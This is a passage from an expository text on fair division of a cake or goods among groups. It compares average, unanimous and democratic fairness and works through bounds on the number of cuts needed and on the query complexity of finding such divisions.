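Democratic fairness at h = 1/2 does not imply collective envy-freeness. For example, if a couple divides a cake with another group, the husband might value the couple's share at exactly 0.5 while his wife values it at 0.3. Half of the couple then does not envy the other group. But he is indifferent between the shares and she prefers the other one, so collectively they envy the other group. Average envy-freeness does imply collective envy-freeness, because the mean is an aggregator.

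### One representative for each group

Average fairness is the easiest of the standards to guarantee, because the average of the members' values, W_j, is itself a value measure. Each group can then be treated as a single agent. If A and B are separate pieces of cake, then V_i(A ∪ B) = V_i(A) + V_i(B) for every member i, and averaging over the members gives W_j(A ∪ B) = W_j(A) + W_j(B). Single points are worth nothing to any member, so their average value is 0, and the average value of the whole cake is 1.

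Segal-Halevi and Nitzan therefore replace group j with one representative agent whose value measure is W_j. The Banach–Knaster procedure for the k representatives produces a connected average-proportional division. Stromquist's 1980 theorem on connected envy-free divisions, which Su proved again in 1999, guarantees that a connected average-envy-free division also exists. Both divisions need only k − 1 cuts, regardless of group size. The argument also works for any positive weights that add up to 1 within each group, so a family could count its adults double and still receive a connected share.

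On the cake with four segments, the representative of Alice, Bob and Chana values the segments at 40, 50, 3 and 3. In the Banach–Knaster procedure she marks the point 1.16, where the cake to the left is worth 48 to her, and her family takes that part. It is worth 64.8 to Alice, 56.4 to Bob and 22.8 to Chana. The representative gets exactly her proportional share, but Chana gets less than half of her own proportional share.

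Unequal entitlements can require extra cuts for groups, as they do for individuals. Suppose that agent 1 is entitled to a third of a cake and values only its middle tenth, while agent 2 is entitled to two thirds and values the whole cake evenly. If both shares are connected, agent 1's share must run from one end into the middle tenth. It then takes up more than 0.48 of the cake and leaves agent 2 with less than 0.52, which is short of two thirds. Giving agent 1 a third of the middle tenth and agent 2 the rest satisfies both, using three intervals. According to Segal-Halevi and Nitzan, k groups with unequal entitlements may need at least 2k − 1 intervals for average-proportionality, and on the order of k log k intervals are always enough.

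One might hope to handle unanimity in the same way, with a representative who values each bundle as the least satisfied member does. An allocation is indeed unanimously proportional exactly when the minimum of V_i(X_j) over the members of each group j is at least 1/k. The trouble is that this minimum is not additive. Segal-Halevi and Nitzan give a small example with three pieces of cake:

| Value to | Piece 1 | Piece 2 | Piece 3 | Whole cake |
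|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Bob | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Chana | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Minimum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The minimum values of the three pieces add up to 2, but the minimum value of the whole cake is 3. Different family members are worst off on different pieces, so these losses offset each other when the family gets all three.

The Banach–Knaster procedure then no longer works. It relies on the fact that if a piece is worth at most 1/k to an agent, the rest is worth at least (k − 1)/k to her. This may be false when a group's value is the minimum of its members' values. If a husband values the left half of a cake at 3/4 and his wife values it at 1/4, the minimum is 1/4 for each half. Su's theorem does not need additive values, but it can ensure only that a group does not rank another share above its own. This couple ranks the two halves equally, yet whichever half it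 gets, one spouse values that half at only 1/4.

The median of the members' values, which determines whether at least half of them are satisfied, has the same defect. In the table above, the medians equal the minimums. Unanimously fair and democratically fair divisions do exist, but proving this requires other methods.

### Finding an average-fair division

The representatives reduce the existence question to the theory of individuals, but they don't do the same for the computational question. Arndt and colleagues describe on the order of k log k queries as both sufficient and necessary for proportional division among k individuals. For average-proportional division, no finite number of queries is always enough, even with two groups of two members each and no limit on the number of intervals.

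Segal-Halevi and Nitzan prove this by reducing the problem to equitable division, in which two individuals must get shares that they value equally, so that V_1(X_1) = V_2(X_2). Take two agents with value measures V_1 and V_2, and create two groups that each contain one copy of both agents. The two groups now have the same mean value measure, W = (V_1 + V_2)/2. An average-proportional division must give each group at least 1/2 under W, and therefore exactly 1/2. This means that

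V_1(X_1) + V_2(X_1) = 1.

Since V_2(X_1) = 1 − V_2(X_2), it follows that V_1(X_1) = V_2(X_2). Any protocol that finds an average-proportional division for the groups would therefore also find an equitable division for the two individuals. Procaccia and Wang proved in *A Lower Bound for Equitable Cake Cutting* (2017) that no finite protocol can find an equitable division.

The obstacle is that nobody can answer a cut query for the group. The protocol can easily evaluate a piece for the representative by taking the mean of the values members report. But the point at which the mean reaches 1/2 depends on all the members' measures, so no single member knows where it is.

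Segal-Halevi and Nitzan (2016), in *Envy-Free Cake-Cutting among Families*, give a direct proof for a pair of agents. A protocol knows the agents' values only for intervals between points that have already come up. With m such intervals, it can return at most 2^m different pieces. A cut query fixes one agent's value for the part up to the new point but leaves the other agent's value open. An adversary can choose that value so that none of the available pieces satisfies V_1(X) + V_2(X) = 1, and can do so again after every query.

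The 2016 paper states the impossibility too broadly, for every case in which at least one group has two or more members. If one of two groups is a single person, she can cut the cake into two parts that she values equally. Each member of the other group then reports her value for one of the parts, and that group takes the part with the higher mean value. The resulting division is average-proportional and average-envy-free, and it requires one cut query and one evaluation per member of the other group. This counterexample does not affect the reduction with two members in each group.

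In practice, an approximate answer is enough, and finding one takes few queries. Procaccia and Wang note that on the order of n·log(1/ε) queries are enough to find a division that is equitable to within ε among n players. Brânzei and Nisan prove in *The Query Complexity of Cake Cutting* (2017) that order log(1/ε) queries can simulate many of the classical moving-knife procedures, provided that the value densities lie between two positive constants. For two groups, repeated halving finds an approximate cut. The members of one group value the part to the left of a trial point, and the next trial point is further right if the mean of their values is below 1/2 and further left if it is above. If no member's density exceeds 2, twenty rounds locate the cut to within about two millionths of the total value.

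Unanimous fairness runs into the same barrier. If the two groups contain copies of the same two agents, each agent must value both shares at exactly 1/2, which is again an equitable division. *Fair Division with Market Values* (2024) uses this argument for divisions that must be envy-free by both the agents' personal values and market value. Two agents with the same personal values are then equivalent to two groups with the same two members, one who judges by personal value and one who judges by market value.

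### Adding up different people's values

The main objection to average fairness is that it requires adding one person's values to another's. Segal-Halevi and Nitzan consider this sum meaningless if the values measure happiness and there is no common scale for the happiness of different people. Unanimous and democratic fairness depend only on how each person compares bundles, so multiplying all of one person's values by ten does not affect whether a division is fair.

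Scaling everyone's total to 1 does not avoid the problem, because it is also a decision about how much each person counts. Suppose that Ana and Bela would each pay 50 a month for sole use of the village hall, and Carl would pay 200. In money, the mornings are worth 40 to Ana, 40 to Bela and 60 to Carl. Together that is 140, less than half of the choir's total of 300. With totals scaled to 1, the mean was 0.63, so the choir's mornings are average-fair on that scale but not in money.

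The usual reply is to treat the values as amounts of money. Segal-Halevi and Nitzan restrict average fairness to values in a common unit such as dollars, and point out that members who like the division more can then compensate those who like it less. Average-proportionality holds exactly when, in every group, the members who value their bundle at more than 1/k of their own total can pay enough out of their surplus to bring all the others up to 1/k. If the values on the four-segment cake are in dollars and the cut falls after segment 3, Frank has 42 dollars more than his fair share, and David and Esther are 18 short each. Frank can pay them both and keep a surplus of 6. If the cut falls after segment 1, Alice and Bob have a combined surplus of 14, which does not cover Chana's shortfall of 38.

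This reply is convincing only if the payments are actually made. If Frank keeps his money, David and Esther still have less than a third of the cake's value, and it doesn't help them that he could have paid. Using money also lets differences in wealth affect the result. Carl may offer 200 because he is richer than Ana and Bela, not because the hall matters more to him, and the mean would then favour his tastes.

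Payments within a group are less able to eliminate envy when there are three or more groups. Suppose a couple receives the first of three bundles. The husband values the bundles at 0.34, 0.56 and 0.10, and the wife values them at 0.34, 0.10 and 0.56. The couple is average-envy-free because its mean value is 0.34 for its own bundle and 0.33 for each of the others. But each spouse would need a payment of 0.22 to stop envying one of the other groups, and neither can pay the other without becoming more envious. Average envy-freeness makes sense here only if the spouses would share gains and losses equally whichever bundle they received.

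### Choosing between the standards

The best argument for unanimity is that it does not depend on a choice of weights. A division is unanimously fair exactly when it is fair under every aggregator, so someone who accepts comparisons between people but cannot say how much each should count can still be sure that such a division is fair. Unanimous envy-freeness requires only each member's ranking of the bundles, not numerical values. Unanimity also suits a single person with conflicting aims. In *Fairness for Multi-Self Agents* (2023), Bade and Segal-Halevi treat such a person as a group of selves, and call an allocation unambiguously fair if it is fair according to every self of every agent. A vote among the selves would be hard to justify if, for example, they are the same person's preferences today and next year.

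However, requiring unanimity can let one dissenter make other groups worse off, as when Dora gave up two evenings for Carl's sake. On a cake, the number of intervals may also have to grow with the number of people, which is tolerable for a few heirs but not for two countries with millions of citizens.

Democratic fairness still has the advantage of needing no common scale, and it resembles how countries might actually ratify a settlement. But it ignores how strongly people feel. A division can be 1/2-democratically proportional when half of each group gets exactly 1/k and the other half gets nothing. Average-proportionality accounts for the size of gains and losses, but it can leave even more people with nothing. If a fraction 1/k of a group's members value its share at 1 and the others value it at 0, the mean is exactly 1/k, so with ten groups, nine-tenths of the members could get nothing.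 Bade and Segal-Halevi object to aggregate fairness for a similar reason, since it may violate the fair-share guarantee for individual members, which they regard as arguably the most basic criterion of fairness.

Collective envy-freeness is too weak to be the only protection, since it held in the earlier example even though both spouses envied someone and had less than a third. It works better combined with unanimous proportionality. Every member then has at least 1/k, and no group would agree to exchange its bundle for another.

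Segal-Halevi and Nitzan base their advice on the number of groups and their sizes. They consider it reasonable to aim for unanimity when a few heirs divide an estate. They recommend democratic fairness when two large populations divide a territory, because two groups can always receive connected shares that at least half of each group accepts. With three or more large groups, such shares may not exist, so they would use average fairness instead, which still allows every group a connected share.

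## Fairness for every member: existence and the number of cuts

With uniform goods, an allocation that is fair to every member always exists, because each group can take 1/k of every good. However, this splits every good into k parts. If four couples inherited forty fields, for example, each couple would hold a quarter of each field. The theory of unanimous fairness is therefore mostly about how few cuts, or how few split goods, are enough to satisfy everyone.

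The proper counterpart of the equal split for a cake is an exact division, in which each of the k pieces is worth exactly 1/k to every agent. "A fraction 1/k of everything" has no direct meaning on a cake, because the value changes from point to point and does so differently for each agent. If the value densities vary smoothly, cutting the cake into very thin slices and dealing them out in turn gives shares that every agent values at nearly 1/k, but this takes a great many cuts.

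### Pieces that everyone values equally

Exact divisions exist because of a theorem that Aleksei Lyapunov proved in 1940. Each piece A of the cake has a list (V_1(A), …, V_N(A)) of the values that N agents give it. By Lyapunov's theorem, the set of all such lists is convex, so it contains the line segment between any two of its members. The empty piece has the list (0, …, 0) and the whole cake has (1, …, 1), so some piece has (1/k, …, 1/k). Removing that piece and repeating the argument on the rest, with 1/(k − 1) in place of 1/k and so on, gives k pieces. Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier brought this kind of argument into the theory of cake division in 1961.

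The pieces given by Lyapunov's theorem may consist of any number of slivers, but small cases suggest that few cuts are enough. A single agent can divide the cake into k pieces she values equally with k − 1 cuts. For two agents and two pieces, a window can slide along the cake, with its width adjusted so that agent 1 always values the part inside at exactly 1/2. The window starts at the left end and finishes over the part that was outside it at the start. If agent 2 values the starting part at p, she values the final part at 1 − p, so at some moment in between she values the part inside at exactly 1/2. Cuts at the window's two edges then halve the cake for both agents.

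For N agents, N cuts are enough to divide a cake into two pieces, A and B, that every agent values equally. The proof uses the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, by which any continuous map from the surface of a ball in N + 1 dimensions to lists of N numbers takes the same value at some pair of opposite points. A point on that surface is a list of numbers x_1, …, x_(N+1) whose squares add up to 1. Each point gives a division of the cake, from left to right, into intervals of length x_1², x_2² and so on, which takes at most N cuts. Interval i goes into piece A if x_i is positive and into piece B if it is negative. Moving to the opposite point changes all the signs, so it leaves the cuts in place and swaps A and B. The map from the point to the list (V_1(A), …, V_N(A)) is continuous, because an interval has length zero when it changes pieces. The theorem therefore gives a pair of opposite points at which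 every agent assigns A the same value. Since A at one point is B at the other, V_i(A) = V_i(B) = 1/2 for every i.

Charles Hobby and John Rice had proved this bound by other means in 1965. Alon and West (1986), in *The Borsuk-Ulam theorem and bisection of necklaces*, derived a version in which N cuts are enough to halve a necklace, a string of beads in N colours. In *Splitting necklaces* (1987), Noga Alon proved that for any N agents, a cake has an exact division into k pieces that uses at most N(k − 1) cuts.

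Alon's proof has two parts. Suppose the bound holds for a pieces and for b pieces. To get ab pieces, divide the cake into a pieces, push the intervals of each piece together to form a smaller cake, and divide each of the smaller cakes into b pieces. The number of cuts is at most

N(a − 1) + a·N(b − 1) = N(ab − 1),

which is the bound for ab pieces. It therefore only remains to prove the bound when k is prime, and for this Alon used a generalization of the Borsuk–Ulam theorem by Bárány, Shlosman and Szücs.

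No smaller bound holds in every case. If each of the N agents cares only about a stretch of cake that nobody else wants, each stretch must be divided among all k pieces, which takes k − 1 cuts inside it. The total is then (k − 1)N cuts. Alon reports in *Fair Partitions* that even a random necklace with many beads of each of N colours almost always needs at least (k − 1)(N + 1)/2 cuts, which is more than half of the worst case.

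### From an exact division to a fair one

Segal-Halevi and Nitzan turn an exact division into a unanimously fair one by letting one person choose. They set aside one of the n agents and divide the cake into k pieces that each of the other n − 1 agents values at exactly 1/k. The agent set aside picks her favourite piece for her group, and the other groups take the remaining pieces in any order. The chooser has her favourite piece and everyone else is indifferent between the pieces, so the division is unanimously envy-free and hence unanimously proportional.

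By Alon's theorem, this takes at most (n − 1)(k − 1) cuts, which leave at most (n − 1)(k − 1) + 1 components. The bound depends on the total number of agents but not on how they are grouped. Among the n − 1 agents who don't choose, those with the same value function count only once, since a piece worth 1/k to one of them is worth 1/k to all of them. If the four couples divide the year at a shared cottage, there are eight people and four groups, so the bound is 21 cuts and a couple might have to pack and unpack five or six times a year.

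### Why n components may be necessary

Segal-Halevi and Nitzan also proved a converse, that anyone who can always find unanimously proportional divisions can also find exact ones. Suppose we want an exact division into k pieces for N agents with value functions V_1, …, V_N. We form k groups. Each of the first k − 1 groups contains a copy of all N agents, and the last has a single member, whose value function V* is the average of V_1, …, V_N. The total number of agents is N(k − 1) + 1.

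Take any unanimously proportional division X of the cake among these groups. Each of the first k − 1 groups contains a copy of agent i, so

V_i(X_j) ≥ 1/k for every i and every j from 1 to k − 1.

Each of the first k − 1 pieces is worth at least 1/k to every agent i, and all k pieces are together worth 1, so V_i(X_k) ≤ 1/k. The single member of the last group values X_k at 1/k or more, and this value is the average of V_1(X_k), …, V_N(X_k), so every V_i(X_k) must equal 1/k. The first k − 1 pieces are then together worth exactly (k − 1)/k to each agent i. Since none of them is worth less than 1/k, each is worth exactly 1/k, and the division is exact.

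Copying all N agents into the last group as well would force the same conclusion, but it would take N − 1 more agents. With the averaged agent instead, the constructed problem has n = N(k − 1) + 1 agents. An exact division for N agents may require N(k − 1) cuts, and hence n components. So for every n of this form, some problems with n agents in k groups have no unanimously proportional division with fewer than n components. With two groups, this covers every n ≥ 2 and matches the upper bound of (n − 1)(2 − 1) + 1 = n, so the worst case requires exactly n components.

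When the groups are of equal size, a simpler example gives the same lower bound. Each agent values only her own stretch of cake, and the stretches cycle through the groups: a member of group 1, then one of group 2, and so on to group k, then another member of group 1. An interval that reaches the stretches of two members of the same group must contain the whole stretch of someone in another group, who then gets nothing. Each component can therefore satisfy only one agent, so n agents need n components. This holds even if each agent wants only a share worth more than zero, rather than 1/k. For the cottage, some preferences of the four couples would require at least eight separate stays. Even with only two groups, giving each group a single interval cannot always satisfy everyone.

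### Dividing in rounds

An exact division does more than proportionality requires, since a member needs her own group's piece to be worth at least 1/k but needn't agree with anyone about how the other groups divide the rest. Segal-Halevi and Nitzan use this freedom to save cuts, as they illustrate with four groups. They first halve the cake into West and East parts that all n agents value at 1/2, which takes at most n cuts. They assign any two groups to the West and the other two to the East, then halve the West for its n_W agents and the East for its n_E agents. This takes at most n_W + n_E = n more cuts, so the total is at most 2n, compared with 3(n − 1) for the direct method.

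Letting some members choose slightly reduces the number of cuts. In the first round, one member from each of two groups can stay out of the exact halving and then choose the half she prefers for her group. Each half has room for two groups, so both choosers can get the half they prefer. In the second round, one person in the West and one in the East can choose. Segal-Halevi and Nitzan thus arrive at 2(n − 2) cuts.

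Leaving one member of each of the four groups out of the first round saves one more cut. Call the two halves A and B, and require that the middle two of the four outsiders' values for A average 1/2. At least two outsiders then value A at 1/2 or more, and at least two value B at 1/2 or more, so two groups can be assigned to each half with every outsider valuing their group's half at 1/2 or more. Swapping A and B changes each value v to 1 − v and changes the average of the middle two in the same way, so the Borsuk–Ulam argument can treat this requirement as one more agent. The first round takes (n − 4) + 1 = n − 3 cuts, and the whole procedure takes 2n − 5. For the cottage, that means 11 cuts instead of 21.

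The same method works whenever k is a power of 2. Segal-Halevi and Nitzan's count is (n − k/2)·log₂ k cuts. With an outsider from every group in every round it becomes

(k − 1) + (n − k)·log₂ k.

Here k − 1 is the number of cuts that k single people would need, and every further member adds log₂ k.

For other numbers of groups, the two parts have to be unequal. With five groups, for example, the aim is to cut off a part worth exactly 2/5 to everyone and assign two groups to it. Walter Stromquist and Douglas Woodall published a theorem in 1985 showing that, for any fraction r and any N ≥ 2 agents, at most 2N − 2 cuts are enough to separate a part of the cake worth exactly r to every agent. The theorem was proved for a circular cake, where the part consists of at most N − 1 arcs with two ends each. Unrolling the circle into an interval adds no cuts.

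One agent can again stay out. Let n − 1 agents agree that one part is worth 2/5 and the other 3/5. Since the two parts add up to the whole cake, the remaining agent must value the first at 2/5 or more, or the second at 3/5 or more. Her group goes wherever that is true, and the other groups fill the places that are left. This takes at most 2(n − 1) − 2 = 2n − 4 cuts. The groups in each part then divide it in the same way, and if each step divides them as evenly as possible, no group goes through more than ⌈log₂ k⌉ rounds (log₂ k rounded up). Segal-Halevi and Nitzan conclude that a unanimously proportional division with at most

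⌈log₂ k⌉·(2n − 4) + 1

components always exists. This beats the bound from exact division from seven groups upwards, and it grows like n log k instead of nk.

### Envy between the two halves

This approach does not work for envy-freeness. Suppose Anna and her husband Alex are in the West after the first round. Both value the East at 1/2, and after the second round each values their own share at a quarter of the year. But only the four people in the East divided it, so Anna might value the two shares there at 0.4 and 0.1 and envy the couple who got the 0.4. To rule this out, all eight people would have to agree on how to halve both the East and the West. The second round would then need twice as many cuts, which eliminates the saving. For envy-freeness, Segal-Halevi and Nitzan therefore have only the bound from exact division, (n − 1)(k − 1) + 1 components, which is of order nk.

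A newer topological theorem by Jojić, Panina and Živaljević improves on this when k is a prime power, such as 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 or 9. *Exact Cut Complexity of Equal-Length Proportional Cake Cutting* (Kawase, Roy and Sanpui, 2026) uses it. Given t value measures and k further agents with preferences over the pieces, there is a partition into k pieces, using at most (k − 1)(t + 1) cuts, in which every piece is worth exactly 1/k under each of the t measures and each of the k agents can be given a different piece that they like best.

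To apply this to groups, let the k agents with favourites be one chooser from each group, and let the other n − k members supply the measures. Each group takes its chooser's piece. The chooser has her favourite and everyone else in the group is indifferent, so the division is unanimously envy-free. It needs at most (k − 1)(n − k + 1) cuts. Having a chooser in every group, instead of one in total as in the old method, reduces the number of cuts for the cottage from 21 to 15.

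Kawase and colleagues study a different question that is a special case of division among couples. They want k agents to receive shares of equal length that are each worth at least 1/k to their owner, as when appointments have a prescribed duration or plots of land a standard area. This is the same as giving every agent a partner who cares only about length, because each share must then have at least 1/k of the length, so all have exactly 1/k. The paper proves that 2k − 2 cuts are always enough for proportionality, for every k, and sometimes necessary. They are necessary when all k agents value only the first 1/k of the cake, since everyone must then get part of that stretch and part of the rest, and each of the two stretches needs k − 1 cuts. For envy-freeness, the paper proves that 2k − 2 cuts are enough when k is a prime power. For other k its bound is of order k^1.525, while the previous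 bound was k(k − 1).

### How far apart the bounds are

Every method so far leaves a gap between the number of components some cases require and the number that is always enough. The table gives both numbers for a few values of k. The "2019" columns give the bounds in Segal-Halevi and Nitzan's published paper, and the "now" columns include the savings from having one chooser in each group.

| Groups | Sometimes necessary | Enough for proportionality, 2019 | Now | Enough for envy-freeness, 2019 | Now |
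|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | n | n | n | n | n |
| 3 | n | 2n − 1 | 2n − 3 | 2n − 1 | 2n − 3 |
| 4 | n | 2n − 3 | 2n − 4 | 3n − 2 | 3n − 8 |
| 5 | n | 4n − 3 | 4n − 15 | 4n − 3 | 4n − 15 |
| 8 | n | 3n − 11 | 3n − 16 | 7n − 6 | 7n − 48 |

When every group is a single person, n equals k and all the formulas under "now" give k, or one connected share each, so the new bounds are tight in this case. For large groups, the improvement is only a constant. With three groups of 100 people each, the upper bound fell from 599 components to 597, while the lower bound is 300. Segal-Halevi and Nitzan asked whether n components are always enough, and the question is still open for three or more groups.

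There is some evidence for a positive answer. Suppose that the same d tastes occur in all k groups, and that each group has one further member with a taste of her own. Then n = k(d + 1). If k is a prime power, the theorem of Jojić, Panina and Živaljević with t = d gives an envy-free division with

(k − 1)(d + 1) = n − d − 1

cuts, so n − d components are enough. These are groups that resemble each other closely, and the copies are what keeps the number down. The difficult cases are the ones in which groups are large and nearly all the members differ.

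### Unequal entitlements

When group j is entitled to a fraction t_j of the cake, dividing in rounds still works, but nobody can act as chooser. Suppose one group is entitled to 1/3 and another to 2/3, and n − 1 agents value the two parts at 1/3 and 2/3. If the last agent belongs to the first group and values the parts at 0.2 and 0.8, the first part is too small for her, but giving her group the second part would leave everyone in the other group with too little. All n agents therefore have to agree on each cut. Segal-Halevi and Nitzan divide the groups into two sets, use the Stromquist–Woodall theorem to find a part that everyone values at exactly the total entitlement of the first set, and repeat this inside each part. This gives a unanimously proportional division with at most ⌈log₂ k⌉·(2n − 2) + 1 components.

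For two groups this is 2n − 2 cuts, twice the n − 1 that suffice when the entitlements are equal. Whether so many are necessary depends on the fractions. Goldberg and Li (2022), in *Consensus Division in an Arbitrary Ratio*, showed that cutting off a part worth exactly r to each of N agents may require about 2N(q − 1)/q cuts, where r is a fraction with denominator q in lowest terms. For r = 1/2 this is N, and for r = 1/3 it is 4N/3. For irrational r, Stromquist and Woodall had already shown that almost 2N cuts may be necessary.

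Goldberg and Li proved that their bound is also sufficient, up to a constant, for many fractions. For r = 1/3, for example, an exact division into three pieces needs at most 2N cuts, which make at most 2N + 1 intervals. One of the three pieces has at most a third of these intervals, and cutting out only that piece takes two cuts per interval, or about 4N/3 in total.

These lower bounds extend to groups by way of the averaged agent. Suppose one group has N agents and is entitled to r, and the other group has a single member whose value function is the average of theirs. By the same reasoning as before, every proportional division gives the first group a part worth exactly r to each of its N agents. So two groups may need about 4n/3 cuts with entitlements of 1/3 and 2/3, and nearly 2n with irrational entitlements.

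For single agents with unequal entitlements, *Cake-Cutting with Different Entitlements* (2018) used the Stromquist–Woodall theorem in rounds to get the bound of order n log n cuts mentioned earlier. *Disproportionate division*, by Crew, Narayanan and Spirkl (2019), used a combinatorial argument to lower the bound to 3n − 4, which is not far above the 2n − 2 cuts that some cases need. Average fairness among k groups therefore takes at most 3k − 4 cuts.

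### How many goods a division splits

If uniform goods are laid end to end, c cuts split at most c of them, so all the bounds above also apply to the number of goods that must be split. Two groups can satisfy everyone by splitting at most n − 1 goods, and k groups can do so by splitting at most (n − 1)(k − 1), or (k − 1)(n − k + 1) if k is a prime power.

Proportionality can be achieved with far fewer cuts, because goods, unlike the parts of a cake, have no fixed order. At most n − 1 goods need splitting, whatever the number of groups. The proof is by counting. The table of shares has mk nonnegative entries, and each column must add up to 1, which gives m equations. Requiring every agent to value her group's bundle at 1/k + z or more, where z is an additional unknown to be maximized, gives n inequalities. The equal split satisfies all these conditions with z = 0, so the largest possible z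 is at least 0, and a solution with the largest z is unanimously proportional.

This linear programme has an optimal solution at a corner of the region that the conditions describe. There are mk + 1 unknowns, so at least mk + 1 conditions hold with equality at a corner. At most m + n of these are column equations or agents' inequalities. The others, at least mk + 1 − m − n of them, each set an entry of the table to zero, so at most m + n − 1 entries are not zero. Every good needs at least one recipient, which accounts for m of these entries and leaves at most n − 1 for additional recipients. The same argument works with entitlements t_j in place of 1/k, so unequal claims do not raise the maximum number of split goods.

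The bound n − 1 is the best possible. Suppose each of N agents values only k − 1 goods, all equally, and nobody else wants those goods. As in the earlier example of single agents with identical values, no recipient can have a whole good in an exact division, so all N(k − 1) goods are split. By the construction with the averaged agent, n = N(k − 1) + 1 agents in k groups may therefore have to split n − 1 goods. For exact division in any fixed ratios, *Consensus Halving for Sets of Items* (2020) proves that some cases with N agents require N(k − 1) split goods, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm that never makes more than N(k − 1) cuts.

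The four couples can thus divide their forty fields proportionally while keeping at least 33 whole, or in an envy-free way while keeping at least 25 whole. When no good may be split, one can still round a fractional allocation to whole goods, but this usually introduces some unfairness.

### Finding the cuts

Finding an exact division of a cake is much harder than proving that one exists, and because of the averaged agent, the same difficulty applies to unanimous fairness. The reduction to equitable division already rules out a finite protocol for two groups that contain copies of the same two agents. According to Kawase and colleagues, none exists even when one of the two measures is public and the task is to find a part with exactly half of the length and half of one agent's value. If the measures are given in full and a small error is acceptable, the difficulty depends on the number of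 cuts. *The Complexity of Splitting Necklaces and Bisecting Ham Sandwiches* (2018) proves that approximately halving a cake for N agents with N cuts is complete for PPA, a class of search problems in which a parity argument guarantees that a solution exists. Goldberg and Li take this as a sign that an efficient algorithm is highly unlikely. *Constant Inapproximability for PPA* (2022) extends the result for necklaces to any constant error below 0.2, even with slightly more than N cuts. Exact halving is harder still, and *Consensus-Halving* (2020) cites a proof that it is hard for FIXP, a class of problems about computing exact fixed points. Goldberg and Li also showed that finding the smallest number of cuts for a given cake is NP-hard. Approximate halving becomes easy when more cuts are allowed. Alon and Graur's method in *Efficient Splitting of Measures and Necklaces* (2020) halves a cake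 in polynomial time to within an error of ε, using at most N(2 + ⌈log₂(1/ε)⌉) cuts. For a hundred agents and an error of one in a thousand, that is up to 1,200 cuts instead of 100.

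## Connected shares

A division that satisfies every member of every group may need as many intervals as there are people. This can be a serious problem for land. Segal-Halevi and Nitzan give the example of India and Bangladesh. Until 2015, India had 102 enclaves inside Bangladesh and Bangladesh had 71 inside India, and some of these contained smaller enclaves of the other country. Including the two mainlands, there were 200 separate pieces of territory. After many years of negotiation, the two countries began to exchange most of the enclaves. Scattered time is also inconvenient, since a team that has a conference room for six separate half-hours cannot hold a three-hour workshop there.

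The simplest division gives each of the k groups a connected share and needs only k − 1 cuts. Such a division always exists under average fairness, but it may not exist under unanimous fairness, even for two groups of two people. Segal-Halevi and Suksompong (2020), in *How to Cut a Cake Fairly*, illustrate the problem with two teams that share a basketball court for a day. In each team, one player cares only about the first tenth of the day and another only about the last tenth. With a single cut, one team plays early and the other late. The cut must fall inside the first tenth to give the late team's morning player any value and inside the last tenth to give the early team's evening player any, so no single cut works for both.

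### One hour for each person

The same difficulty limits how many members of each group a connected division can satisfy. Suppose Alice, Bob and Chana's family and David, Esther and Frank's family divide the use of a hall from 14:00 to 20:00, and each person wants one particular hour:

| Hour starting at | 14:00 | 15:00 | 16:00 | 17:00 | 18:00 | 19:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted by | Alice | David | Bob | Esther | Chana | Frank |

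If Alice's family takes the first three hours and David's family the last three, then Alice, Bob, Esther and Frank get their hours, but David and Chana get nothing. Any single interval that contains both Alice's hour and Bob's also contains David's. To satisfy all six people, the families have to alternate every hour, which divides the hall's time into six intervals.

This is the cyclic pattern that showed why unanimity may take n intervals, and Segal-Halevi and Nitzan use it for any number of groups of equal size. An interval that satisfies c members of one group contains at least c − 1 complete hours that belong to each of the other k − 1 groups, so at least (c − 1)(k − 1) people get nothing because of it. Suppose the division has L intervals and satisfies S people in total. Adding up over the intervals, at least (S − L)(k − 1) people get nothing. Together with the S satisfied people, they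 cannot number more than n, so

S + (S − L)(k − 1) ≤ n, which gives L ≥ (kS − n)/(k − 1).

If the division satisfies at least a fraction h of each group, then S ≥ hn, and

L ≥ n(hk − 1)/(k − 1).

The bound holds even if "satisfied" only means getting some part of one's hour.

The bound is n for h = 1, as for unanimity, and 0 for h = 1/k. For any h above 1/k it grows in proportion to n, so once the groups are large enough it exceeds k and rules out connected shares. For two groups of 1,000 people, the bound rises from 0 to 40 intervals when the fraction of each group to be satisfied rises from half to 51%. For three groups of 100 people, satisfying half of each group may take 75 intervals.

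### Satisfying one member in k

Connected proportional shares always exist when h = 1/k. Segal-Halevi and Nitzan find them by adapting a moving-knife procedure that Dubins and Spanier published in 1961. Suppose three families, each with 30 people, divide a stretch of coast. A knife moves along it from west to east until ten members of some family value the part behind the knife at 1/3 of the whole or more, and that family takes the part. Until that moment, fewer than ten members of each other family valued the part at 1/3 or more, so at least 20 members of each value the rest of the coast at 2/3 or more.

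The procedure then follows 20 such members in each of the two remaining families and ignores the others. The knife moves on until ten of the 20 in one family value the new part at 1/3 or more, and that family takes it. In the last family, at least ten of the 20 value the new part at no more than 1/3, so the remainder is worth at least 1/3 to them. Ten of the 30 members of every family now have a proportional share. With k families, the same steps give a proportional share to 1/k of the members of each family.

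In practice, members can mark points instead of watching a moving knife. Each member marks where the part behind the knife would reach 1/3, and a family's stopping point is the tenth mark from the left among its members. This takes at most one cut query per person in each round. Average and unanimous fairness have no finite protocol in general, so democratic fairness at this level is easier to compute as well as easier to guarantee.

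Like the Banach–Knaster procedure for single agents, this procedure does not prevent envy. Guaranteeing envy-freeness for 1/k of the members of each family requires a different argument, which comes from the proof that connected envy-free shares always exist for single agents.

### The proof for single agents

Su presents Forest Simmons's proof with three people, here called Ada, Ben and Cleo, who want to divide a cake with two cuts. The pieces, from left to right, have lengths x₁, x₂ and x₃, which add up to 1, so each division corresponds to a point of a triangle. At each corner one piece is the whole cake, and along each side one piece is empty.

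We now divide the triangle into many small triangles and assign every vertex to Ada, Ben or Cleo so that each small triangle has one vertex of each. We ask each vertex's owner which piece they would choose from the division that vertex represents, and label the vertex with the number of that piece. Nobody chooses an empty piece, so the three corners have the labels 1, 2 and 3, whoever owns them, and all the labels along the side where piece 3 is empty are 1 or 2. The other two sides follow the same rule.

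Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928 that any labelling with these properties contains a small triangle with all three labels. We can picture the big triangle as a house and the small triangles as its rooms, and call an edge a door if its ends have the labels 1 and 2. On the outside of the house, doors can occur only along the side where piece 3 is empty. The labels on that side begin with 1 and end with 2, so they change an odd number of times, and each change is a door. The number of outside doors is therefore odd. A room with the labels 1, 2 and 3 has exactly one door, a room with the labels 1, 1, 2 or 1, 2, 2 has two, and all other rooms have none.

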